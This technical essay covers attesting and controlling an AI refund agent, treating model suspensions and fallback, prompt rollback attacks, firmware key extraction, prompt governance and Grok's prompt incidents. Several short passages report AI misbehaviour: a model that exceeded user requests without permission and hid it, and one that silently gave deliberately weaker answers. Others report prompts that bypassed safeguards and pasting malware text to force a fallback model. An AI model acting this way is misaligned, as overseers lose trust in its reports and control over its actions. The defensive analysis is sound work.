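The cause was an export control directive from the US government. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) gives its arrival time as 5:21 pm Eastern Time on 12 June. The directive barred access by any foreign national, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. Its other models remained available.

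Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that researchers at Amazon had found prompts that got past Fable 5's safeguards and made it identify software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code to demonstrate how an attacker could use a vulnerability. Anthropic objected that less capable models could do the same and that a narrow bypass didn't justify a recall. It also says that the directive gave no details of the security concern. This is the company's own account of a dispute in which it had an interest.

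aicentral's *Grounded* reports that the withdrawal had taken effect by 9:59 pm, at most 4 hours 38 minutes after the directive arrived. Requests to either model then returned a "not found" error that pointed to Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic also had to reach customers who used the models through other companies. A notice from Amazon's cloud service, reproduced in IsDown's *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026), states that Anthropic had asked Amazon to revoke access for all users in all regions.

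Some US organisations regained access to Mythos 5 after the government approved this on 26 June. The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 on 1 July, 19 days after the suspension. Customers of other cloud companies had to wait for those companies to restore it.

If the refund agent had been pinned to Fable 5, it would have stopped working that evening, without the 60 days' notice that Anthropic gives for a scheduled retirement. The retailer could have limited the interruption by testing its current prompt and tools with just one other model and having the payment service approve that combination in advance.

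The payment service should have recorded Fable 5 as suspended rather than known bad. The concern was about software vulnerabilities, which was no evidence that the agent had mishandled refunds, so old refunds didn't need review. But the service shouldn't have restored the old entry automatically when Fable 5 returned, because the model now had a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. Anthropic acknowledged that the classifier would block harmless coding and debugging requests more often, and a blocked request could go to Opus 4.8 instead.

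The effect may have been large for some tasks. IBTimes UK's *'Do Not Small Talk Me, I'm Expensive, I'm Paranoid'* reports that when BridgeMind, a benchmark group, reran its coding tests, the debugging score fell from 86.2 to 25.9. The group blamed frequent switches to Opus 4.8. Nobody has independently verified these figures, and a refund agent does very different work, but the figures are still a good reason for the retailer to repeat its tests before the payment service accepts the name again.

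Later decisions to hold back models did not require anyone to revoke a version in use or change an appraisal policy, because customers didn't have the models yet. In September 2026, OpenAI chose not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, as CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* (2026) reports. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI pulls new AI model release following widespread security worries*, OpenAI did so because, in internal tests, the model sometimes went beyond what the user had requested, without permission, and it obscured what it had done. On 30 November, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

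### Changes during a session

An agent's configuration can also change while its credential is still valid. Appraising the agent again after every change would be slow and mostly pointless. The payment service needs a new appraisal when the earlier one didn't cover the change and the change could affect how the agent decides on refunds.

#### A new tool

A new tool needs an appraisal before the model reads its description, because a malicious description can do harm even if the agent never calls the tool. If the payment service has already approved the tool and its policy permits any combination of approved tools, the loop code can compare the tool's hash with the approved one and continue. Removing a tool is usually harmless, but removing the one that asks customers for confirmation should end the session.

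#### Fallback to another model

A model can change in the middle of a conversation. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* explains that when a safety classifier blocks a request to Fable 5 in Anthropic's apps, an Opus model answers instead by default. The user sees a notice, and the conversation stays on Opus until the user switches back. The classifiers check everything the model reads, including files and search results, so text the user didn't write can also cause a switch.

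If a refund agent has this kind of fallback, a customer could paste a passage about malware into the chat to move the agent to a model that is easier to persuade. The payment service should therefore approve the fallback model with the same prompt and tools before the session begins, so that a switch needs no new appraisal. If it hasn't, the loop code should hold back any refund until the service has appraised the new combination.

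In Anthropic's API, fallback is off unless the customer configures it. Without fallback, a blocked request returns status code 200, which normally means success, with a stop reason that shows the model did not complete the answer. The loop code has to check the stop reason, or it may treat the blocked request as finished.

An agent can report a switch only if the provider discloses it. According to aicentral, Fable 5 at launch gave deliberately weaker answers to some requests about developing language models, without telling the user. Anthropic apologised within two days and promised to make all such fallbacks visible.

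A provider can also redirect a model name on a fixed date. TecAdmin's *AI Model Retirements 2026–2027* (2026) reports that from 1 December 2026, Google routes requests for `gemini-2.5-pro` and `gemini-2.5-flash` to newer models. A session that began the evening before would continue under the old name with a different model. Because the date is known in advance, the payment service can set all credentials for those names to expire by then.

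#### Sub-agents

Some agents start sub-agents, which are separate model loops that handle part of a task, often with their own prompts and tools. The original appraisal covers a sub-agent only if the evidence includes the sub-agent's configuration. The payment service doesn't need to appraise a sub-agent that translates a customer's message and can't pay refunds, but the main agent shouldn't blindly trust the sub-agent's output.

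A sub-agent that can pay refunds needs its own appraisal and its own credential. If it used the main agent's credential, its requests to the payment service would appear to come from an approved agent even though its own prompt had not been approved. Separate credentials also let the service cancel one sub-agent's access without stopping the other agents.

#### Linking the credential to the configuration

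The payment service can detect these changes by recording the configuration's hash in the credential. Each refund would then involve these steps:

1. The payment service sends a nonce.
2. The measured loop code signs the nonce, the refund amount and the hash of the current configuration, including the model that handled the request.
3. The service compares this hash with the one in the credential and checks that its policy still accepts that configuration.
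4. If both checks succeed, it pays. If the configuration has changed, it asks for full evidence and runs the policy again before paying.

The rule for each change follows from what the policy already covers:

| Change during the session | New appraisal before the next refund? |
|---|---|
| The retailer lowers the temperature from 0.2 to 0.1 | No, if the policy accepts the whole range |
| The retailer replaces the prompt | Yes |
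| The agent gets a tool that the service has not approved | Yes, and before the model reads the description |
| The agent falls back to a model approved with this prompt and these tools | No |
| The agent falls back to any other model | Yes |
| The agent starts a sub-agent that cannot pay refunds | No |
| The agent starts a sub-agent that can pay refunds | Yes, for the sub-agent |

If the answer is no, the loop code still reports the new configuration, and the service checks the new hash against the policy before recording it. Otherwise, the configuration would appear to have changed without explanation at the next refund.

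## Rollback attacks with an old but still accepted version

Linking a credential to a configuration shows the payment service which prompt an agent is running, but not whether the agent should have moved to a newer one. During a gradual rollout, the service has to accept both prompt 11 and prompt 12, which adds confirmation of large refunds. Until the service revokes prompt 11, anyone who controls a machine can carry out a rollback attack by going back to the old prompt and still get a credential.

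### The attack on the refund agent

Suppose the retailer rents its machines from a hosting company, and an employee there is working with a fraudster. The retailer has moved every machine to prompt 12, but the payment service has kept prompt 11 on its allow-list in case one of them is late. The attack needs no forgery:

1. The employee restarts a machine with prompt 11 and the manifest that the retailer signed for it.
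2. The measured loop code compares the prompt with the manifest. They match, so it starts the agent.
3. The payment service sends a new nonce, and the machine signs it together with the manifest's hash.
4. The verifier finds a valid signature, the right nonce and an accepted prompt, so the agent gets its credential.
5. The fraudster requests a large refund on somebody else's order, and the agent pays without asking that customer to confirm.

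All of this evidence is true and fresh, so the nonce doesn't help. The TEE has also worked as designed, because it protects the running agent from the host but lets the host decide what to start.

The attack has four preconditions:

- The policy still accepts the old version.
- The attacker can choose which version starts, for example by controlling the host, the storage or the deployment tool.
- The attacker has a complete copy of the old version, including any manifest that the loop code checks.
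- The old version has a flaw that the attacker can use.

The payment service directly controls only what its policy accepts. The retailer can make the other conditions slightly harder to meet. A hosting company normally has copies of old files, and encrypting them helps little if a key service releases the key to any machine that passes appraisal. The flaw may also be public, if the release notes for prompt 12 describe it.

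The retailer's own staff might also roll back to prompt 11 because customers complained about having to confirm refunds. The evidence and the risk to the payment service would be the same as if a criminal had done it.

### Other attacks that use old material

A nonce does prevent replay attacks, in which the evidence itself is old. WhatsApp's Private Processing lacked a nonce when Trail of Bits audited it. The server identified itself with a certificate containing a hardware-signed report and a hash of the server's public key, but nothing from the client. Hess and colleagues explain that the server could therefore reuse one certificate for any number of connections. An attacker who extracted the matching private key once could impersonate the server from then on, using ordinary hardware and without further access to the original machine. Trail of Bits rated this as high severity and says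 Meta now includes in every report a random value that the client generates for that connection.

The Update Framework (TUF), a specification for distributing software securely, defines a freeze attack as one in which an attacker keeps giving a client the same old update information, so that the client never detects a newer version. If the hosting company blocked the retailer's release of prompt 12, an honest machine would go on running prompt 11 and reporting it correctly. TUF puts an expiry date on the update information, so a client that receives nothing new can detect the problem once the old information expires.

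An attacker can also restore old data without changing the program. *Defending against VM Rollback Attack*, by Xia, Liu and colleagues, describes how a host can save a virtual machine's memory, disk and processor state, then resume from that snapshot later. Hosts do this for maintenance, but it can also undo a security check. For example, a limit on wrong passwords is useless if the host can keep restoring the machine to a time before the first attempt. If the refund agent keeps its only list of paid refunds on the machine's disk, a host that restores yesterday's disk can make it pay some of them twice. The agent may be running prompt 12 throughout, so no rule about prompts would prevent this. The payment service can avoid the problem by keeping its own list of paid refunds.

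Firmware rollback replaces the software beneath the TEE with an older version. It can do more damage than rolling back a prompt, because flawed firmware may sign false statements about everything that runs above it.

| Attack | What is old | Does a nonce prevent it? | Typical defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay | The signed evidence | Yes | A nonce |
| Rollback to prompt 11 | The prompt in use | No | Removing prompt 11 or setting a minimum version |
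| Freeze | The latest update the machine has received | No | Expiry dates |
| Restored data | The agent's stored records | No | A hardware counter or a log of restarts |
| Firmware rollback | The software that signs the evidence | No | Signing keys that depend on the version |

### Giving prompts an order

A policy can require "prompt 12 or later" only if the verifier can determine which of two prompts is later. It can't determine this from their hashes. If the hash of prompt 11 begins with 7c41 and the hash of prompt 12 with e49b, the hash of prompt 13 could just as easily begin with 02d8. Hash functions are designed to scatter their outputs, so neither the numerical value of a hash nor its distance from another indicates a prompt's age.

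The order has to come from a release number, which must be tied to the prompt text. The refund agent's signed manifest can tie them together because it contains both the release number and the hash of the prompt template. The measured loop code already checks the template against the manifest, and the evidence includes the manifest's hash. The verifier then checks the retailer's signature on the manifest, checks the manifest against the hash in the evidence, and compares the release number with the minimum.

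Leaving out any of these steps lets an operator run prompt 11 under another number. If the loop code took the number from an environment variable, the operator could set the variable to 12. If nobody checked the signature, the operator could write a new manifest that pairs the number 12 with the hash of prompt 11. And if the loop code didn't hash the template, the operator could supply the genuine manifest for prompt 12 but load the text of prompt 11.

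The retailer also has to give each release a unique number. If it signs two different texts as release 12, the payment service can't tell from the number which one it is accepting. The signing program should therefore reject any number it has already used.

### Defences against rollback

The simplest defence is to delete prompt 11 from the allow-list as soon as the last honest machine has moved to prompt 12. This needs no release numbers, and it works however many copies of the old prompt an attacker has kept. But somebody has to remember to do it, because an unused entry causes no errors and can stay on the list for months, useful only to an attacker.

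During the rollout, the payment service can record the highest release each machine has presented and refuse anything lower from that machine. A machine that ran prompt 12 on Tuesday can't return to prompt 11 on Wednesday, while a machine still waiting for the update keeps working. The dishonest employee could still use one of the waiting machines, or a new one with no history.

Once the rollout is over, a minimum version closes these gaps. Raising the minimum to 12 excludes prompt 11 and any earlier release that somebody forgot to remove. This applies to every machine, including those the service has never seen.

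#### Hardware counters

A monotonic counter is a number in protected hardware that can go up but not down, even if somebody restores every disk. At each start, the loop code could compare the manifest's release number with the counter, stop if the release number was lower, and raise the counter if it was higher. The payment service could rely on this check only if the evidence covered the code that makes the comparison. Even then, a machine that had never received prompt 12 could start prompt 11, because its counter would still be low.

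The hardware may not have such a counter. Burke, Vahldiek-Oberwagner and colleagues (2025), in *It's a Feature, Not a Bug*, note that early versions of Intel's SGX included trusted counters, but most recent TEEs, such as Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV, do not. Without one, an operator needs a separate security chip or a trusted counter service. For the choice between prompts 11 and 12, a number stored by the verifier gives much the same protection with less equipment.

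Counters are more useful against restored data. Several research systems hash all the stored objects into one digest and sign it together with the counter's value. The signed result is called a seal. Each time the data changes, the counter goes up and the system makes a new seal. If the host restores records sealed at 41 when the counter stands at 42, the program rejects them, even though their signature is valid.

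Xia and colleagues chose to keep a log rather than ban old states, because cloud companies have good reasons to restore virtual machines. A small trusted layer beneath the virtual machine records every boot, shutdown, suspension and resumption, with the time from a trusted source and a hash of the machine's state. The machine's owner can look for unexplained returns to an old state, or forbid returns to any state from before a certain time. A dishonest host can claim the machine crashed to explain a boot with no matching shutdown, so the owner has to ask for other evidence of the crash. Xia and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who knows the owner's rules may still get past them.

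#### Reference values that expire

Short-lived reference values expire unless somebody renews them. Suppose each prompt's approval lasts 24 hours and the retailer renews the current ones every six hours. When the retailer stops renewing prompt 11, its approval lapses within a day, without any action by the payment service. This also limits a freeze attack on the verifier, since an attacker who blocks new reference values can keep the old ones in use for at most a day.

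The disadvantage is that sound prompts expire as well. If the retailer's signing system failed just before a renewal, every prompt would expire 18 hours later, and the payment service would then refuse all the retailer's agents. With a longer lifetime, there would be more time for repairs, but a withdrawn prompt would also stay usable for longer.

#### Public logs

A public log can show that the retailer published a version, but not that the version is current. An append-only log keeps prompt 11 forever, so a verifier that accepts any prompt in the log will still accept it. The public logs of prompt hashes that NCC Group describes for WhatsApp would help against rollback only if the entries also recorded an order or an expiry date.

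The WhatsApp audit covers this problem in a separate finding that transparency artifacts did not expire. Trail of Bits rates it informational, the lowest severity in the audit, and Meta has resolved it. The payment service would benefit from checking that the agent's manifest is the newest one in the log for that agent. It would need a recent copy of the log, because an old copy would still show prompt 11 as the newest.

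### Version numbers that old software can falsify

The loop code can be trusted to report the release number of prompt 11, because the prompt is only text for the model and has no control over the evidence. But an attacker who takes control of an old version of the software that produces the evidence can make it report any version number.

The WhatsApp client had this weakness. It required a minimum patch level for AMD's firmware, but it read the level from a field that the firmware itself filled in. Hess and colleagues describe how compromised firmware at an old patch level could put the newest level in this field and pass the check. The check therefore rejected old firmware only if it reported its level truthfully.

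AMD already provided a better source for the number. On processors with SEV-SNP, the key that signs the evidence depends on the firmware version. Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, explain how the processor derives it. The chip contains a secret root seed, and its built-in start-up code hashes that seed repeatedly to make a chain:

S255 = root seed

S(i−1) = Hash(S(i))

Firmware at version 3 receives a key derived from S3. It can calculate S2, S1 and S0 by hashing further, but it would have to reverse the hash function to get S4, so old firmware can't produce the key for a newer version. On the EPYC Milan processors that Shen and Qin studied, the boot loader, the SEV firmware and the processor's microcode each have a version number from 0 to 255, and each adds a stage to the derivation.

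AMD issues a separate certificate for each key, and the certificate contains the version numbers. A verifier can compare these version numbers with those in the report. Compromised firmware can change the report, but it can't change AMD's certificate or sign with the key for a newer version. After auditors rated the lack of this check as high severity, Meta added it to the WhatsApp client, which now enforces minimum patch levels written into its source code.

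#### Google's published minimums

A customer who wants to set a firmware minimum has to know which versions are safe. Google Cloud's *Security bulletins* give the numbers for one serious flaw. On 3 February 2025, Google announced that an attacker with administrator access to a physical machine could compromise virtual machines protected by SEV-SNP. It had already fixed its own servers, and it published minimum versions for customers who wanted to check. In Rego, with invented claim names, the rule would be:

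```
firmware_ok if {
    input.tcb.boot_loader >= 4
    input.tcb.snp_firmware >= 24
    input.tcb.microcode >= 219
}
```

A machine with SEV firmware 23 should fail even if its boot loader and microcode are newer than required, because a high number for one component doesn't make up for a low number for another.

Google tells customers to look for these versions in the attestation report, but that advice seems incomplete after the WhatsApp finding. The customer's software should also compare the report with AMD's certificate before it applies the rule.

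Customers can't check most fixes this way. Of the seven bulletins that Google Cloud published for these virtual machines between February 2024 and April 2026, only this one gives minimum versions. In five others, Google says it has applied the fixes or mitigations, so a customer has to trust Google or get the minimum versions from the processor's manufacturer.

A fix may also leave a version number unchanged. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* (2026), a bulletin about a flaw that Shen reported, notes that one package of fixes for Milan did not change the boot loader's version number. A policy that checks only for a minimum boot loader version can't distinguish machines with this package from those without it.

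#### The Milan study

Version-bound keys protect against firmware rollback only while the root seed stays secret. Shen and Qin extracted it from an EPYC Milan processor, the first generation to support SEV-SNP, using software alone. They first ran their own code on the security processor, the part of the chip that signs the evidence, by exploiting a flaw in how the chip loads firmware. AMD had acknowledged this flaw in 2021 without giving details. They then recovered the seed by exploiting missing write protection in the circuitry that stores the chip's permanent secrets.

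Anyone who has the root seed can calculate every key in the chain and can therefore forge evidence for the newest firmware, with a valid signature and the right certificate, on a chip that started out with old firmware. AMD introduced version-bound keys to prevent such forgery. Its earlier SEV processors signed with one permanent key, so an attacker who downgraded the firmware and extracted the key could forge evidence for any version.

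The attack requires full control of the host's software and the ability to replace its firmware. An outsider would find it hard to get both, but the dishonest employee at the hosting company could have them, and a TEE is supposed to protect against a host with this much control. Shen and Qin demonstrated the attack on one Milan model and do not claim that it works on later generations. They reported the first part to AMD on 6 January 2026 and the second on 8 April, and AMD asked them to keep the first part confidential until 12 May.

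Raising the minimum firmware version does not protect the payment service here, because forged evidence can contain any version. The service could refuse all Milan processors. It could also accept only listed chips, which would exclude an attacker's own machine but not a listed machine whose host had extracted the seed.

WhatsApp's client did not check the chip's identity at the time of the audit. Hess and colleagues warned that keys from compromised AMD processors were freely available online, and that AMD still issued seven-year certificates for those chips. Meta has since begun publishing the identities of its authorised machines in an external log, which the auditors consider a partial fix.

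### When the newer prompt is the harmful one

Suppose instead that prompt 11 was sound and prompt 12 introduced a serious flaw, such as accepting any photograph as proof that a parcel arrived damaged. The retailer wants to go back to prompt 11 immediately, but the payment service has raised its minimum version to 12, so it refuses prompt 11 and still accepts the flawed prompt 12.

Lowering the minimum version to 11 lets the retailer recover, but the policy still accepts prompt 12, because a minimum can't exclude a version above it. If a hardware counter enforces the minimum, nobody can lower it.

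The retailer can solve this by issuing the text of prompt 11 again as release 13. The payment service then raises the minimum to 13:

| Text | Release number in the signed manifest | Minimum of 12 | Minimum of 13 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound text, first issue | 11 | Refused | Refused |
| Harmful text | 12 | Accepted | Refused |
| Sound text, second issue | 13 | Accepted | Accepted |

This works only if the evidence covers the release number as well as the text. Releases 11 and 13 contain the same text, so a verifier that receives only the text's hash can't tell which one is running. If the number came from an unmeasured setting, an operator could also run the harmful text and report it as release 13. The manifests avoid both problems because each contains a release number and a text hash under one signature, so the manifests for releases 11 and 13 have different hashes.

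If the retailer put the release number in the prompt's text instead, the prompt's hash would change, but so would what the model reads, and test results tied to the old hash would no longer apply. With the number in the manifest, a test of the prompt with the same model, tools and settings is still valid. But if the tools have changed since release 11, release 13 may be an untested combination.

An allow-list of prompt hashes makes it easier to go back to an old version, because the payment service can swap the two hashes without a new signature from the retailer. A minimum is better at excluding old versions that people have forgotten. A policy can use both, with a minimum for routine updates and a short list of exceptions such as release 12, which can stay on the list until the minimum reaches 13. With separate generation numbers like SBAT's, the minimum would not have risen for a routine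 release like prompt 12.

### Rebound's authorised rollback

Burke and colleagues built Rebound to support this kind of recovery without letting attackers restore any version they choose. Earlier counter-based systems treat every return to an old state as an attack, but administrators often return to an earlier release when a new one crashes or turns out to have a security flaw. Rebound treats an authorised rollback as a new version that reuses old content, just as release 13 reuses the text of prompt 11.

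All changes go through a reference monitor, a trusted program that runs in a TEE and that clients can attest. The monitor maintains three records: a catalogue of versions, a register of named snapshots, and an audit log. Each is an append-only tree of hashes, so nobody can remove or alter an entry without changing the hash at the top. The monitor combines the three top hashes into one:

R = Hash(catalogue || snapshots || audit log)

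It then seals R together with the value of a monotonic counter. Only the R sealed at the counter's current value is valid, and the monitor checks every version against that R.

If the retailer wanted to go back to an earlier prompt, the process would be as follows:

1. An administrator requests the rollback and gives a reason, which the monitor writes to the audit log.
2. The monitor finds the requested version and checks it against the current R.
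3. It checks that the administrator has the required approvals and that nobody has withdrawn the version.
4. It adds a new version to the catalogue, with the old content's hash and a pointer to where that content first appeared.
5. It records the completed rollback, seals the new R and raises the counter.

To withdraw a version, the monitor adds a "tombstone", an entry that makes the version ineligible for any later rollback. The harmful prompt 12 might then lead to this history:

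| Counter | Operation | Prompt in force afterwards | What the monitor records |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | Update | Prompt 11 | A new version |
| 41 | Update | Prompt 12 | A new version |
| 42 | Rollback | The text of prompt 11 | A new version with a pointer to version 40 |
| 43 | Withdrawal | The text of prompt 11 | A tombstone for version 41 |

The tombstone has to be part of the same seal as everything else. If the monitor kept its list of withdrawn versions separately, an attacker who controlled the storage could supply an old copy of the list, with a genuine seal, from before prompt 12 was withdrawn. Rebound rejects such a copy because it doesn't match the current R. An attacker might also crash the machine halfway through a change and try to get the unfinished result accepted. To prevent this, Rebound raises the counter by two after any crash, which invalidates anything prepared for the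 next value.

These protections are strongest against an outsider who controls the host or the storage. An authorised administrator can still roll back to a flawed version that nobody has withdrawn. The audit log will show who did it and when, but by then the agent may have paid fraudulent refunds. Burke and colleagues suggest measures such as requiring two of three people to approve a tombstone, but they treat writing such policies as out of scope. For the refund agent, the payment service would still need its own minimum version or allow-list, because a rollback that the retailer authorised could expose the service to losses.

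The full text of *It's a Feature, Not a Bug* describes its security analysis of Rebound as informal, although the abstract on a co-author's website claims a formal proof of Rebound's security properties. The paper's arguments are clear, but they assume that the hardware counter, the TEE and the signatures all work correctly. The Milan study is a reason to be cautious about that assumption on some processors.

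Burke and colleagues measured Rebound in GitLab, a platform for building and deploying software. They used the SQLite database, a small language-model program called llama2.c and a ten-line test program, each with 5 to 25 versioned files or other objects per release. They ran each test ten times on virtual machines with SEV-SNP. Building and deploying SQLite took about 230 seconds with Rebound and 220 without it. For the two smaller programs, Rebound added less than a second. A rollback took about 20 seconds, of which Rebound accounted for less than one.

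Operations take longer as the history grows. After about 100 releases of 25 objects, each operation took half a second to a second per object. Burke and colleagues say that one can multiply this figure for larger sets, so updating all 25 objects might take 12 to 25 seconds. They attribute much of the delay to the software library they used for hash trees. A refund agent has only a handful of parts, so its updates would probably take a few seconds, which is short compared with the time a person needs to approve a rollback. However, the tests used conventional programs, and nobody has reported testing Rebound with an agent's prompts.

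### Old instructions that return by accident

Old instructions can come back without an attacker. In July 2025, xAI suspended its chatbot Grok on the social network X after it posted antisemitic replies and praise for Hitler. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes the company's explanation. At about 11 pm Pacific Time on 7 July, xAI changed code that supplied Grok's input. The change unexpectedly added deprecated instructions, which remained in use for 16 hours.

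xAI noticed the replies on the morning of 8 July and ran experiments to find the instructions responsible. Willison (2025) reproduces the three it identified. One told Grok not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct, and another told it to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering. According to xAI, they led Grok to repeat extremist views from other people's posts. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes deeply for Grok's horrific behavior* reports that the company blamed the system prompt and not the underlying model. This is xAI's own account, and outsiders can't check it against the code.

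A minimum version might not have prevented this, because the old instructions arrived in a new release. Suppose an update to the refund agent's loop code, version 2.3.5, inserted a sentence from prompt 9 that told the agent to approve refunds quickly. The code's version number would go up, but the prompt's release number would stay at 12. The hash of the prompt template would also stay the same, because the loop code would add the sentence after checking the template.

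An allow-list of loop-code hashes would at least require somebody to approve version 2.3.5, although a reviewer could easily overlook one sentence in a large update. Hashing the finished instructions just before they reach the model would be more reliable. If changing values such as the date were masked first, the extra sentence would produce an unknown hash, and the payment service could refuse the credential. The retailer could also compare the new text with the last approved text and find the sentence without experiments.

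xAI removed the deprecated code, reorganised the system and began publishing Grok's new system prompt on GitHub, a public website for source code. Anyone can now read that prompt, but without evidence from xAI's machines, a reader can't confirm that Grok is running the published text.

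## Who may change the policy, and how others can check

Grok's deprecated instructions returned by accident, but an employee can also deploy a bad prompt deliberately. An appraisal policy prevents this only if that employee can't edit the policy.

If an agent gets a new prompt every week, somebody has to add each new hash to the payment service's policy, so the policy itself becomes software that changes often. Anyone who can edit the policy can make the verifier accept any prompt, without forging a signature or attacking the TEE.

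The Confidential Computing Consortium's *Verifier Governance* (2025), a paper by an industry group, compares a compromised verifier to a compromised certificate authority. It distinguishes the company that runs the verifier's hardware, the company that runs the verifier service, and the tenant, who writes the policy. These can be the same company. If the payment service rented its verifier from the cloud company that hosts the refund agent, the cloud company would be judging its own machines. In such cases, the paper suggests using a separate verifier service or closely monitoring the cloud company's.

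### The unauthorised change to Grok's prompt

On 14 May 2025, Grok repeatedly brought up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated posts on X. xAI said that an "unauthorized modification" to the reply bot's prompt at about 3:15 am Pacific Time had directed it to give a specific response on a political topic (VentureBeat, *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout*). The company added that its code review process for prompt changes "was circumvented" (Bloomberg Law, *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches*, 2025). Newsday (2025) attributes the change to an xAI employee, whom the company did not name.

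xAI had given a similar explanation three months earlier, when Grok briefly blocked results saying that Elon Musk and Donald Trump spread misinformation. According to Nolan (2025), in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*, co-founder Igor Babuschkin said that an employee had pushed an unapproved prompt change. In a post that Willison, in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, reproduces, Babuschkin wrote that the employee had expected the change to help and had asked nobody for confirmation.

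These are the company's own accounts, and its statement on the May incident doesn't explain how the employee got around the review. Whether a hash check would have stopped the change depends on what else the employee could edit:

| What the employee controls | Result of a hash check |
|---|---|
| The prompt only | The check refuses the new prompt, because its hash is not on the allow-list |
| The prompt and the allow-list | The check accepts the prompt after the employee adds its hash |
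| The prompt, with a deployment tool that lists whatever it deploys | The check accepts the prompt, because the tool adds the hash |
| The prompt and a proposed change to the allow-list, which a second person must sign | The check refuses the prompt unless the second person signs |

The third arrangement is convenient for a company that changes its prompts often, because nobody has to update the list by hand. But an employee who gets a prompt past the review also gets it past the hash check. The check adds protection only if approval depends on something the employee can't supply alone.

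Somebody outside the employee's control also has to act on the result. If the check runs on a server the employee administers, the employee can switch it off. For the refund agent, the payment service is a separate company, so a dishonest employee at the retailer can change the prompt but can't edit the service's allow-list. The service loses this protection if it accepts any prompt with the retailer's signature.

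xAI promised measures to stop employees from changing the prompt without review, as well as a monitoring team working around the clock, according to WSVN's *A rogue employee was behind Grok's unprompted 'white genocide' mentions*. The first promise is only as good as its enforcement. xAI already had a review process, and somebody went around it.

### Two approvers and separate keys

With two-person approval, the verifier itself enforces the review. One employee of the payment service proposes a policy, and two authorised people sign its hash. The verifier loads the policy only if it finds two valid signatures from different people on its list of approvers, so an employee who skips the review can't get a policy loaded.

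The same rule has to cover the list of approvers. Otherwise, one person could add a second account and sign twice, or reduce the required number of signatures to one.

Requiring two signatures helps little if the second person signs without reviewing the change. Approvers need the prompt's text, a comparison with the previous version and the test results, because they can't judge a prompt from its hash alone. For a change to the rules, a formal comparison of the old and new policies can show what the new one would accept that the old one would not. A payment service with several policy changes a day should probably reserve careful review for changes to prompts and tools, and let a program approve routine changes within fixed limits.

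Separate keys protect against a different failure, the theft of a key. Suppose the retailer signs each release with one key, and the payment service's approvers sign the policy with others. The verifier requires both a signed manifest and a listed hash:

| What an attacker has stolen | Can the attacker get a harmful prompt accepted? |
|---|---|
| The retailer's release key | No, because the prompt's hash is not in the policy |
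| The approval keys of two people at the payment service | No, because the prompt has no manifest signed by the retailer |
| The release key and two approval keys | Yes |
| The key that signs attestation results | Yes, without changing the policy |

As the last row shows, the approval process can't protect the payment service by itself, because someone with the verifier's result-signing key can produce a passing verdict without appraising any evidence. The Confidential Computing Consortium therefore requires operators to keep a tamper-proof record of changes to such keys, and to replace a key after a suspected compromise. It also recommends letting tenants supply their own signing keys.

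### Numbering policies and binding them to their reasons

If the payment service simply overwrites its policy file, nobody can later find out which rules let an agent through. The Confidential Computing Consortium requires a tamper-evident history that records who approved or applied each change and which policy decided each case. The payment service could keep a signed record like this for every policy, with invented values:

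```
{
  "policy": 58,
  "previous_policy": "sha256:77d0...",
  "rules_and_values": "sha256:b91c...",
  "change": "add prompt 15, remove prompt 11",
  "new_prompt": "sha256:3f8e...",
  "test_result": "sha256:a60d...",
  "approved_by": ["reviewer-2", "reviewer-5"],
  "valid_from": "2026-12-07T10:00Z",
  "expires": "2026-12-14T10:00Z"
}
```

The verifier puts the policy's number and hash into each attestation result. If reviewers discover that policy 58 was a mistake, the service can find every credential issued under it and review those agents' refunds. Each policy record contains the previous policy's hash, so someone who alters policy 40 would also have to alter and re-sign every later record.

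The record also binds the policy to the prompt and the test result that justified it. Duddu, Caulfield and He (2026), in *KNOX*, use a similar binding for policies that a program writes. Their system is a regulatory sandbox, an isolated environment in which regulators can check an AI agent's behaviour before its release. It generates a new policy for each task as follows:

1. A language model called the planner reads the user's request and lists the tool calls it expects, in order.
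2. The system adds the operating-system calls that those tools need, the applicable regulations and a stop condition, such as a time limit.
3. The TEE signs a hash that covers the request, the tools' declared needs, the regulations and the finished policy.
4. A second language model carries out the task. A monitor inside the TEE compares each tool call with the expected one and blocks any that differs.

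If somebody later replaces the policy with one that also permits sending e-mail, the new policy won't match the signed hash, so a regulator can detect the substitution. Generating and attesting a policy took about 4.5 milliseconds, at most 0.1% of the time the planner needed. In tests with three models, the monitor blocked every tool call that departed from the plan. The tools returned placeholder answers, so these tests show that the comparison works but not how often a real task would need an unplanned call.

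The binding is only as reliable as its inputs. If an insider added network access to a tool's declaration, the planner would produce a looser policy with a valid signature. A regulator therefore needs an approved value for the declarations too. Duddu and colleagues also acknowledge that the hardware evidence doesn't directly show that the machine installed the operating-system filters the policy requires, and they leave that measurement to future work.

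For the refund agent, the same method would prevent anyone from reusing the approval for prompt 15 to justify a different rule. The approvers would still have to judge whether the test was any good.

### An old policy presented as current

An attacker who controls the storage from which the verifier loads its policy can also replace the current policy with an old one. For example, policy 57 still accepts prompt 11, so the attacker can restore policy 57 and then run prompt 11. The signatures don't prevent this rollback attack, because two approvers did sign policy 57.

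An expiry date or a hardware counter can limit this attack, as with old prompts. The payment service has a simpler defence. Each result identifies the policy that produced it, so the part of the service that issues credentials can refuse any result from a policy older than policy 58.

WhatsApp's Private Processing protects its servers from stale rules in another way, which the October 2026 edition of Meta's white paper calls a "most restrictive policy". With each request, the WhatsApp app sends a timestamp, its minimum firmware versions and the log-signing keys it trusts. The server compares these with its own values before it checks the other servers that will help with the request. It uses the later timestamp and the higher minimums, and requires the app to trust every key the server relies on.

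Suppose the payment service sent its verifier a minimum prompt release of 13 with each appraisal, while the verifier's stored policy had a minimum of 12. The verifier would use 13. If the service sent 11 instead, the verifier would use 12, so an outdated message couldn't loosen the policy. With allow-lists, the verifier would likewise accept only hashes that appear on both lists.
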